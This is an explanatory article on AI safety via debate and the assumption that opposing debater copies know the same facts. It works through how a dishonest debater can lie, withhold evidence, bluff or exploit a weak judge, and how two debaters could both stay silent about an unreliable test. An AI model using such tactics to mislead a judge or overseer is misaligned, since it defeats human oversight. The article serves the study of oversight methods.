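# The assumption that opposing AI debaters share identical knowledge

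## AI debate and the idea that both debaters know the same things

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a human or a weaker AI model, and this judge decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a limit of human feedback. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one and reward it. On harder tasks even recognition fails, because the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for the person to spot. A second AI system, rewarded for finding flaws in the first one's answer, might point it out.

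Researchers usually use two instances of the same trained model as the debaters. Many of them infer from this that each debater knows every fact relevant to the debate that the other knows. This is the equal-knowledge assumption, and part of the argument that honesty wins debates depends on it. A fact that only one debater knows is called private information.

The assumption applies only to the debaters. The judge is supposed to know less than either of them, since a judge who knew as much would hardly need the debate. Experimental papers often call a debate "information-asymmetric" when the debaters have read a text that the judge has not, but the two debaters can still know the same things.

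### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

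The judge in step 4 needs an instruction, such as the one in the 2018 paper: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict then serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Because both debaters can be the same model, this is a form of self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, the user can take the answer from step 2 without holding the debate, on the theory that a model trained to win debates has learned to give answers that survive them.

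The outline has changed little since. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop of debate, human verdict and reward, and builds on it a hypothetical argument that a developer could make for the safety of an AI system doing research inside an AI company. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael also starts from copies of an AI trained to argue for opposing answers.

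Two departures from the 2018 rules are common. Experimenters often assign the answers instead of letting the debaters choose, so the honest debater defends the correct answer with true statements and the dishonest debater has to defend a wrong one. Irving and colleagues did this in their own experiments, reasoning that if the honest debater beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. The other departure is to have both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does this because previous work had found that alternating turns can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second.

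### Why lying is supposed to be the harder job

The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it. They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

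In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards him. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't think of anything else that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

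The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or the average temperature in Alaska. A full case for either destination would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because a strong opponent chose where to attack. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect play, a single path is enough for a judge of modest computing power to settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the opposing debater was playing reasonably and raising all the relevant criticisms.

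This is where equal knowledge matters. Suppose that Alice has read the passport office's emails and Bob has not. Alice can now invent a delay in a single sentence. Bob may suspect the lie but has no evidence against it, and a judge who treats an unanswered objection as sound will choose Alaska. The same can happen without bad faith. If the delay is real and only Alice knows about the expedited service, she can leave it out, and the judge will again reject Bali because of an objection that the missing fact would have answered. In both cases, Bob may be as clever as Alice but lacks the fact he needs to answer her.

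Irving and colleagues describe a small game that clearly shows this dependence. Two human debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. They can say anything about it, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge during the debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he does not do so, the judge can infer that Alice told the truth. The group played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult. But the judge can make this inference only because Bob sees the same photograph as Alice. If he saw a different photograph, or none, he would also stay silent, and the judge could conclude nothing from his silence.

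### Matched strength and shared knowledge

The 2018 paper does not explicitly state the equal-knowledge assumption. In its section on symmetry, Irving and colleagues were concerned with capability. They wanted the debaters to be "approximately matched in strength", because an Alice much stronger than Bob might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They thought this would be easy to arrange by using the same weights for both debaters and training by self-play.

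The debaters in "AI safety via debate" also share facts because, under the first rule of the game, both see the question, which can include supporting material. One of the paper's examples, "Should we interview Eve?", comes with a résumé and links to past work. Both debaters would get the résumé even if they were entirely different models.

They also saw that debaters who are given the same question still can't see each other's thoughts. Chess players who share a board can't either, and when thinking time is limited, chess becomes somewhat like a game with hidden information. To address this, they suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output.

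*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on their debate research at OpenAI, used a much stronger premise. The researchers had added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate, and they wanted to prove that this would expose a dishonest debater that keeps shifting position. The proof relies on the two debaters being copies of each other, so that "they know everything the other knows." This means that the honest debater knows in advance how the dishonest debater would answer a question or, if the answers would vary, how likely each one is.

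The two wordings set different requirements, and a pair of debaters can meet one but not the other. Two equally good lawyers with different case files are matched in strength, which is all the 2018 passage requires, but each can make claims about documents the other has never read. A trainee who has read the senior partner's whole file may know everything the partner knows about the case and still lose to the partner in court. The 2020 premise is also a lot to infer from the word "copies", since it covers the opponent's future answers as well as facts about the world, and it is total, whereas the earlier one was approximate.

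Barnes's later account suggests that copying was not meant to ensure shared knowledge on its own. Explaining the same step to Filan, Barnes said that the honest debater should know what the other is planning to answer because the two are copies of the same model "and also sharing activations". The human trials also support this reading. Barnes and colleagues tested their rules on people debating tricky physics problems. The proof assumes that AI debaters share knowledge, but the human debaters were not copies of each other, so the team relied on good-faith communication to bring each debater close to knowing everything the other knew. Under one set of rules, a debater surprised by an opponent's answer in cross-examination could have the debate rewound and played again with that answer known.

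### Four things that "the same knowledge" can mean

Whether copies really get it for free depends on what a copy is, and three terms are needed to answer that.

A neural network's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. They determine how the model responds to any input and hold what it has learned in training. Copies of a model have the same weights, much as two laptops can have the same program installed.

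The context window holds the text a model can refer to when it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, likens it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. The window includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far, the results of any tools the model has used, and the reasoning it writes before answering.

A model produces text by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains that commercial services can give different answers even when the user sets this randomness to zero.

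A language model with weights θ and context *c* gives a probability distribution p(*y* | *c*, θ) over possible output texts, and sampling draws one text *y* from it. Saying that two debaters have the same knowledge could mean that they have the same weights, that they have the same context, that their sampled answers contain the same facts, or that they are equally good at using those facts. Debaters with identical weights can still differ in the other three ways.

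Whether debaters have the same context depends on what the experimenter shows each of them, and a typical experiment arranges this as a separate step. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), both debaters read a passage from a reading-comprehension test and argue for opposing answers, while the judge sees only the transcript. To measure the judge's accuracy, the experimenters pit two identical copies of a debater against each other. Copying the debater equalises θ, and giving both copies the passage equalises the part of *c* that matters most. If only one copy received the passage, the debaters would know different things despite being identical models.

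Identical recall is harder to arrange. Even when θ and *c* are both identical, the debaters share only a distribution over answers, and each samples from it separately. Bob's weights may well contain the fact that expedited passports take two weeks, but if that fact surfaces in only some of the answers he could give, then in some debates Alice will think of it and Bob will not. Barnes and colleagues allowed for part of this by having the honest debater know how likely each of the opponent's answers was. But those probabilities don't tell the honest debater which answer the opponent will give, and knowing them doesn't ensure that the honest debater's own answer contains the right fact when it is needed.

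Skill is the last of the four, and one human debate tests it more cleanly than any pair of AI copies could. Beth Barnes once played both sides of a debate on a physics question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was confident that without friction the two must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine, and so was fairly sure the Bernoulli argument was wrong. But the honest side could not point to the flaw, even though both sides had the same knowledge.

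Barnes and Christiano generalised the difficulty later in 2020, in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters know is false, but in which neither can find the faulty step. The paper's simplified example uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of two primes that nobody had found. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but saying which would require learning something about where the factors lie. Equal knowledge and skill do not help here, because neither debater has enough skill to find that out.

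A debater's chance of winning also depends on which side it argues and when it moves. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* has the debaters swap sides and averages the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The order of moves mattered in the 2018 paper's only machine experiment, in which both debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. Both debaters chose pixels with the same search procedure, so neither had better information or a better method. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. Making the liar commit to a digit beforehand raised those figures to 83.8% and 86.7%, nearly closing the gap between moving first and moving second.

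## What the honesty argument needs equal knowledge for

The most precise version of the argument that honesty wins comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Their theorem is about which questions this weak judge can settle with the debaters' help.

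### A reply to every move

Without debaters, the judge can settle only what H can work out from q alone. A single debater, Alice, can help by supplying something to check, as a finished sudoku is easy to check even when it was hard to find. The answer is then "yes" if there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1. Now Bob joins and tries to make H output 0, so Alice needs a statement that survives every reply he could make. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the condition for a two-move debate is

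∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

and for a longer debate it is

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

If Alice's claim is true, she has a winning opening and a winning follow-up to whatever Bob says. If it is false, the formula's negation is true, so Bob has a winning reply to whatever Alice says. With perfect play, Alice therefore wins exactly when her claim is true.

Complexity theorists already knew how to write every problem in PSPACE in this alternating form, with a polynomial number of moves. PSPACE consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The theorem follows almost immediately, because when the H from the alternating form is the judge, optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

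The theorem doesn't list equal knowledge as a condition because the set-up already guarantees it. Both debaters see q, and with unlimited computing power each can work out everything that follows from it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that makes the dependence easier to see. Its condition begins with "for every input x" before listing the moves, so the winning reply can differ for each x. A debater can choose the right reply because both debaters see x. If only Alice saw x, Bob would need a single strategy that worked for every x he thought possible, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

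### The step where Bob chooses a half

The 2018 paper illustrates the theorem with a debate about how many prime numbers are below 2ⁿ. The judge can quickly check whether one number is prime, but 2ⁿ numbers are far too many to check. Alice states the count for the whole range and the count for the lower half, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. Bob says which half she got wrong. She splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

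Six of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice says there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks the upper half, which has only two. Alice then says that one prime is between 8 and 11, which leaves two for 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She puts one at 12 or 13, which leaves one for 14 or 15, and he picks that pair. She admits that 14 isn't prime, so her count requires 15 to be. Bob points to 15, the judge finds that it is divisible by 3, and Alice loses.

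The argument needs equal knowledge every time Bob picks a half. If the total is false, at least one half's count must be false too, and Bob can tell which because he can count the primes himself. If he couldn't, he would have to guess. Alice could always confine the error to one half, and as soon as Bob picked the other, she could tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win. His chance of ending at the false number would be 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 16 here and about 1 in a million for numbers of up to 20 bits.

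The judge does very little work in this debate because Bob does the searching. In one protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the gate's address, its alleged output and its two inputs, which take at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. They also prove that a judge can settle any problem within reach of an efficient debate by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Because the judge checks so little, more depends on Bob's choice of gate. If the million-gate circuit had a single bad gate and Bob picked at random, he would find it about once in a million debates.

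### Why weak debaters turn an open game into a hidden one

When thinking time is limited, debate resembles a game with hidden information, as chess does. Irving and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that using a model of limited capacity can make a perfect-information game, in which the players see everything, act like an imperfect-information one such as poker.

A poker player who doesn't know whether an opponent holds an ace has to bet the same way in both cases. Bob is in the same position when Alice announces the number of primes in a large range and he can't count them himself. He has to respond the same way whether her total is true or false, because he can't tell which it is. Nobody has hidden the answer from him, and it follows from arithmetic, but he can't compute it in time. This limit is one of two reasons the paper gives for stating its hopes in terms of Nash equilibria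 instead of optimal play. The other is that some versions of debate have simultaneous turns. The limit matters for honesty because good poker players bluff, and bluffing works when the opponent can't tell a bluff from a strong hand.

Limited computing power and private information therefore have similar effects on the game, although the remedies differ. More computing time might let Bob count the primes, but no amount of it would reveal the contents of a document he has never seen.

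### A test log that only Alice can read

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a program passed all its tests. Alice has the test log, with one line for each of the 1,000 tests, and she says every test passed. The chance that this is true is 0.4. If it is false, exactly one line records a failure. The judge will read ten lines that Bob chooses, and will accept Alice's claim unless one of them shows a failure.

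If Bob also has the log, he points to the failing line whenever there is one, so he catches every lie and the judge is never wrong.

If Bob doesn't have the log, he can only pick ten of its 1,000 lines at random, so he has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the failure. The judge wrongly accepts the claim whenever it is false and Bob misses the failure, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594. A judge who always rejected Alice's claim would err only when the program had passed, which is 40% of the time. This debate is therefore worse than no debate, even though Bob has done nothing wrong and the judge has followed a rule that works perfectly when Bob is informed. The judge would have to read at least 334 of Bob's randomly chosen lines before accepting unrefuted claims became better than rejecting every claim.

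If Bob has the log and finds no failure, the judge can be certain that the tests passed. With the same numbers but no log for Bob, ten clean lines raise the probability that they passed only from 0.4 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.594), or about 0.402. A judge who knew that Bob had no log would go back to rejecting the claim, and the debate would then do little harm or good. The harm occurs when the judge wrongly believes that Bob has the log and so treats his failure to find anything as proof that the tests passed. Training makes this worse because the verdict is also the reward, and Alice would win 99 of every 100 debates in which she hid a failure.

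### What Bob needs for a refutation

Giving Bob only part of the knowledge he lacks doesn't help much. If he learns that some line failed but not which one, he knows that Alice is lying but still finds the failing line only 1 time in 100. He can tell the judge that she is lying, but he would also gain by saying so if the log were clean, so the judge has little reason to believe him.

Now suppose that Bob knows it is line 618, but company policy forbids the judge to open the log. If Bob names the line and Alice says that it passed, the judge can't check who is right.

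To refute a false claim, Bob therefore has to know that it is false, know where the judge should look, and have an exhibit, meaning a piece of evidence that the judge can check directly. Equal knowledge gives him only the first two. If Alice knows that line 618 failed, so does Bob, but whether the judge can look at line 618 depends on the rules and on what records exist.

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Even if both watched it land, and so have identical knowledge of it, the judge has no evidence for deciding between them. The example comes from a discussion of questions too large to show to a human, such as one about a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky. A debater may reveal a small region of the picture or part of a web page, but only if what it reveals cannot be a lie.

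Their proposal to let debaters read each other's activations leaves the same problem. They expect it to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute." Bob might see in Alice's activations that she doesn't believe what she is saying, but the judge can't read activations, so Bob's report would be another unsupported statement.

Debaters who know exactly the same things can also have trouble locating a flaw. Sometimes neither can find it, as with the claims about the factors of RSA-2048. In other cases, no single step is false. The prime-counting method also works for simulations. Alice gives the state at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step. This fails if each step involves chance, because Alice can choose random events that are each plausible but wildly improbable as a sequence,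 such as a hundred coin flips that all come up heads. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random numbers in advance and including them in the question would turn the chance events into facts that both debaters know. They doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially where small changes have large effects.

Bob can also attack some claims without knowing where the lie is. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a judge will believe a statement if most correct, published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the majority is really against her, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts on her side. So if Bob checks one of the papers she counts on her side at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching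 her. Ten random checks would raise that to about 94%. But if she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one misdescribed paper is enough to change the majority, and Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

Alice's claim about the test log is an extreme case of this fragility, since one bad line in a thousand makes it false. Li and colleagues let Bob win if he can show that a claim is too sensitive to small errors in its parts. This is reasonable for evidence that calls for fuzzy human judgment, which is what they have in mind, but it would be awkward for a test log, because judges often have ordinary reasons to ask whether every test passed. Random checks also still require access, since Bob can catch Alice with a randomly chosen paper only if somebody can open and read it.

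### A model that shows both debaters the whole world

The complexity argument leaves the debaters' knowledge implicit. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) make it explicit in the rules of their debate game. The game starts with a world w, a complete description of how things are, drawn at random from the set of possible worlds. Both debaters see w and the question. They choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns making arguments. The judge then performs one experiment, which reveals something about w, and divides a zero-sum reward between the debaters. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

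Since both debaters know w and hear every argument, the arguing phase is a zero-sum game of perfect information, like chess. For any pair of answers, the game has a fixed value that perfect players can work out before the arguing starts. This lets Kovařík and Carey analyse the choice of answers separately from the arguing. That separation would fail if the debaters saw different things, because neither could work out the value from what it had seen.

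"Feature debate" is a simplified version of debate in which the world is a list of numbers, called features, and each argument reveals one of them. The judge can verify one feature per debate. The analysis leaves out false statements on the grounds that lying would be a bad move, since the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. This refutation requires the opponent to know the feature's true value and name the feature, and the judge's test to provide the evidence. An opponent who couldn't see the feature would have to guess whether to use the judge's only test on it.

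An honest debater can lose even when neither side can lie and both know everything. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if all of K features equal 1, and they do. The honest debater has to reveal all K features to prove it, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each debater gets N arguments, debate leads to the truth on any question that depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If the question depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach its maximum.

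Whether a test log is clean is this kind of question, with K = 1,000. In feature debate, Alice would need 1,000 turns to prove that every test passed. In the earlier example, Bob had the log, and ten lines at most were enough to establish the same thing, even if none of them showed anything of interest. Kovařík and Carey's judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, and so infers nothing from what Bob chose not to reveal. The judge in the test-log example does draw that inference, which is why the debate can be so short, but the inference is sound only if Bob has the log. Without equal knowledge, an honest Alice may still be able to prove her case, but she has to show all of it.

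The paper's model also includes a simple version of the passport dispute. It adds an "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix" to a question. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and it recovers only after the honest debater reveals the fix. The paper describes this as a stalling tactic, since the honest debater uses up a turn each time. But if the honest debater can't see the fix, the estimate stays at zero and they lose the debate.

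Kovařík and Carey list unequal knowledge as an extension but do not analyse it. The debaters would receive imperfect and possibly different observations of the world, I₁(w) and I₂(w), instead of the world itself. Kovařík and Carey think this is especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone should go to for dinner. They treat differences in ability separately, and suggest modelling them by giving two debaters the same algorithm but different amounts of computation.

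Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, later compared the two situations directly. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether rises in the minimum wage have gone with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical cases in support and the other has eight. Each submits four, and the politician checks them, so an economist who submits a false case loses at once. Both economists can find four good cases, so checking them doesn't determine a winner. But the politician can announce arbitrary preferences in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, and the economist with more cases to choose from will usually satisfy them better.

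If each economist knows which cases the other has, there is a rule that picks the right side with an error of at most 0.0035%. If they don't, the politician can still use a simpler rule, which is to rank all the possible submissions at random and pick the side whose submission ranks higher. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and only 70 ways to choose four from eight, so the error is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%, which is still small but more than 50 times the other figure. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some gap is unavoidable in general. With shared knowledge, the error can fall faster than any fixed power of the ratio between the two sides' options. With private information, in some cases it can fall only in proportion to that ratio. The loss is modest here because every submission is an exhibit and nobody can lie.

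In their oddest result, the honest debater becomes weaker when it has more moves to choose from. When each debater has one move from rock, paper, scissors, and the honest debater's move always beats the dishonest debater's, a judge who follows the ordinary rules of the game never errs. If the honest debater has all three moves instead, it can no longer infer the opponent's move from its own. It therefore doesn't know which of its moves will win, and no rule can bring the judge's error below 1 in 6.

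### When both debaters welcome the same mistake

All of this assumes that at least one debater wants to expose a bad argument, which the zero-sum reward is supposed to guarantee. But alignment researchers pointed out in a 2020 online discussion that two AI systems with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they assign different probabilities to events. One participant gave the example of a person who believes a piece of food is chocolate and an enemy who believes it is poison, so both are happy for the person to eat it.

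Debaters who know different things could both expect to gain from letting the judge use a bad method. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a 0.5 chance of winning if the argument continues, and the judge proposes to stop and decide by a quick, unreliable test. Alice and Bob have seen different documents, and each thinks the test will give them a 0.7 chance of winning. Neither mentions that the test is unreliable, because each expects to do better if the judge relies on it. If they had the same beliefs, the chances they gave themselves would add up to 1. Any test that improved Alice's chances would then reduce Bob's, and he would have a reason to object.

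The participant who offered the chocolate example had assumed that the debaters were copies of each other, and thought this would eliminate most such cases, leaving those in which the copies somehow diverged during the debate. The participant couldn't see how that would happen, but conceded that this wasn't a strong argument. Copies given different documents, however, can disagree before the debate begins.

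## What theory says about contests between differently informed parties

The PSPACE theorem covers players who see the same question, so it no longer applies once two copies have read different documents. Two other bodies of theory cover players who see different things. Complexity theorists have studied what a weak referee can learn from two powerful rivals when it hides some information from each, and they found that this secrecy makes the referee stronger. Economists have studied what a judge can learn from rivals who hold genuine evidence and may hide it. The ignorance in the complexity results differs in kind from that of debaters with unequal knowledge, so those results are less encouraging for such debates than they sound.

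### Refereed games

In a refereed game, an efficient referee has to decide whether an input x has some property. Two provers have unlimited computing power. The yes-prover tries to make the referee accept x, and the no-prover tries to make the referee reject it. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) gives the usual standard for success, which is that the prover who is right must be able to win with high probability, whatever the other one does. AI debate with an idealised judge is a game of this type.

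When both provers see every message, the referee can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which is the theorem that Irving and colleagues applied to debate. Feigenbaum's survey *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) reports that this result still holds if the referee reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript, or even if the no-prover makes every move at random.

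On questions of pure computation, the coin-tosser can be a good enough opponent for Alice even though it knows nothing, provided that she has to state her claims as polynomials. In the prime-counting debate, which has no such requirement, a Bob who guessed would almost never end at the false number. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false one has the wrong value almost everywhere and a random question will probably expose it. The referee can check the last value without help because it has the whole input. But polynomials are a very unnatural language for arguing, and nobody has a similar encoding for a claim about when a passport will arrive.

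If the referee talks to each prover privately, it can settle exactly the problems in EXP, the class that a computer can solve in exponential time. Most complexity theorists believe that EXP is larger than PSPACE. The upper limit comes from an algorithm by Koller and Megiddo (1992) for two-player zero-sum games in which each player remembers everything it has done and heard. The algorithm finds the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which contains every way the game could go. A refereed game's tree is at most exponentially large, so a computer can work out in exponential time who should win. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that the referee can reach this limit. They also showed that one private question to each prover, with one answer from each, is enough for all of PSPACE, which takes many turns when messages are public.

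*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) also considers provers with imperfect recall, which forget some or all of what happened in earlier rounds. This forgetting again strengthens the referee. In the table below, NEXP consists of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, and coNEXP consists of problems whose "no" answers do. EXP with an NP oracle means exponential time plus single-step answers to questions in NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check.

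| What the provers see and remember | What the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see every message | PSPACE |
| Private messages, one round | PSPACE |
| Private messages, many rounds | EXP |
| Only the yes-prover forgets | NEXP |
| Only the no-prover forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | At least EXP with an NP oracle |

The last row gives only a lower bound. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) reports an upper bound at the second level of the exponential hierarchy, which may be larger than the class in the lower bound.

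### Why secrecy helps the referee

A short calculation shows what a liar loses by not knowing what else the referee has asked. A number starts at 1 and doubles three times, so the correct record is 1, 2, 4, 8. Alice, the liar, says it ends at 16. The referee knows the starting number and the doubling rule, but will compare only two neighbouring entries.

If Alice knows which two, she always passes. For the last two she gives 8 and 16, for the middle two 2 and 4, and for the first two 1 and 2. Each pair obeys the rule, even though the three pairs don't fit together.

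Suppose instead that she has to answer for each entry without knowing which other entry the referee has asked about. Her answers then form a fixed list that starts at 1 and ends at 16, and no such list doubles at all three steps. A referee who picks a pair at random therefore catches her at least one time in three.

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, observe that provers with no memory essentially act as oracles, which return a fixed answer to each question, whereas memory lets a prover adapt its lies from round to round. Private channels alone have a weaker effect. Alice remembers what she has told the referee, but she can't adjust her story to Bob's objections because she doesn't know what Bob has told the referee. The records in the actual theorems are exponentially long, so a random check would almost never land on a single bad step, and the proofs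 need encodings that spread an error across the whole record.

Chen and colleagues call imperfect recall a strong assumption. It is one for human witnesses, but a developer can easily arrange it for AI debaters by starting another copy with an empty context or going back to a saved one. Cross-examination uses imperfect recall, and in theory it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP.

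### Secrecy that the referee creates

In all of these games, both provers know x. Feigenbaum puts it on a tape that both provers and the referee can read. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, use a much weaker referee, which knows a circuit but not its input and may look up only one random point in an encoded version of that input. They suggest that a customer could hire two competing cloud companies to run a computation and need to trust only one of them. But they still give both provers the complete input.

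The only information the provers in these theorems lack is therefore messages. The referee has all the messages, decides who sees which, and could reveal any of them at any time. It can't do this with a fact that Alice knows and Bob doesn't, because it doesn't know the fact either.

Suppose only Alice knows whether a bit b is 0 or 1, and she claims it is 1. Bob can't tell the two cases apart, so he behaves the same way in both. If b is 0, Alice can say exactly what she would have said if it were 1. The referee therefore sees the same conversation in both cases and accepts her claim with the same probability, p. The referee's chance of error is 1 − p when b is 1 and p when b is 0. These add up to 1, so in at least one case the chance of error is at least 1/2. Private channels and forgetful provers can't change this, because they don't produce any message that depends on b.

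Telling Bob the value of b would not be enough because the referee would still have nothing to check, as with the coin that nobody reveals. In the theorems, the referee can read or query the input x. The theorems would cover a private document if it became part of x, but then Bob would have to read it too.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) comes closer to disputes about the world. A learner has to choose the more accurate of two black-box models, and finding the truth about any one case is expensive. For models that predict how proteins interact, it may require making the proteins and imaging them. The provers' advantage over the learner can be better access to this ground truth rather than greater computing power. In the simplest protocol, the learner sends sample cases to both provers, who report what each model predicts and what is true. If they disagree, the learner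 checks one disputed value and from then on believes the prover who was right about it.

One experiment is enough because Canetti and colleagues assume that one prover follows the protocol honestly, so a prover that gives a wrong value must be the liar. For some tasks, they can guarantee that the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times the better model's error, for any ε above zero. With a single prover, a comparable guarantee would require the learner to check the truth at almost every point.

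The rule fails badly if the honest prover is ignorant. Suppose it has no laboratory and guesses some of the values. The learner tests one of those guesses, finds it wrong, and believes the liar about everything else. An error proves dishonesty when the provers are equally informed, but otherwise it may only reflect a lack of information.

AI debate can't assume an honest prover either, because it is supposed to produce honesty. Canetti and colleagues note that protocols like theirs often seem to keep their guarantees when both provers are strategic and have opposite goals. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) instead drop the zero-sum contest and pay each prover separately. In their example, the referee wants to know whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The first prover either says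 no and earns $1, or supplies a colouring. The second earns $1 for approving the colouring, $2 for pointing to a link whose ends match, and nothing for a false accusation. If the second prover can see the colouring, both provers do best by telling the truth.

If the checker cannot see the colouring, however, these payments reward approval. Approving earns a guaranteed $1, while accusing a random link earns an average of two cents if one link in 100 is bad. The checker will therefore approve everything, and the other prover, who earns $2 for an approved colouring, can submit any colours it likes. The rewards are not zero-sum, but the referee makes the same mistake as the judge who trusts Bob's silence about a test log that Bob has never read.

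### What a judge can infer from silence

In economists' models, the parties usually hold evidence that they can withhold but can't forge, such as an audited account, which works like a debater's exhibits. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker can reason strategically and is well informed about the issues and the parties' preferences.

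Suppose a judge has to estimate the condition of a bridge. An inspector has graded it from 0 to 100, and every grade is equally likely. Alice has the report and wants the estimate to be as high as possible. If the judge assumes an average grade of 50 when she stays silent, she will show the report whenever the grade is above 50. Silence then implies a grade below 50, or 25 on average, so Alice would also do better to show a grade of 40. The same reasoning keeps lowering the judge's estimate after silence, until only a grade of 0 is worth hiding. Economists call this unravelling. A judge who responds to silence by assuming the worst learns the truth from Alice alone and doesn't need her opponent, Bob.

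This judge has to know that Alice has a report, what it could contain and which way she is biased. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the decision maker is poorly informed or strategically naive, competition doesn't generally solve the problem. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce how much the decision maker has to know or work out. This is the important case for debate, because the judge is weak by design and the debaters have exactly opposite goals.

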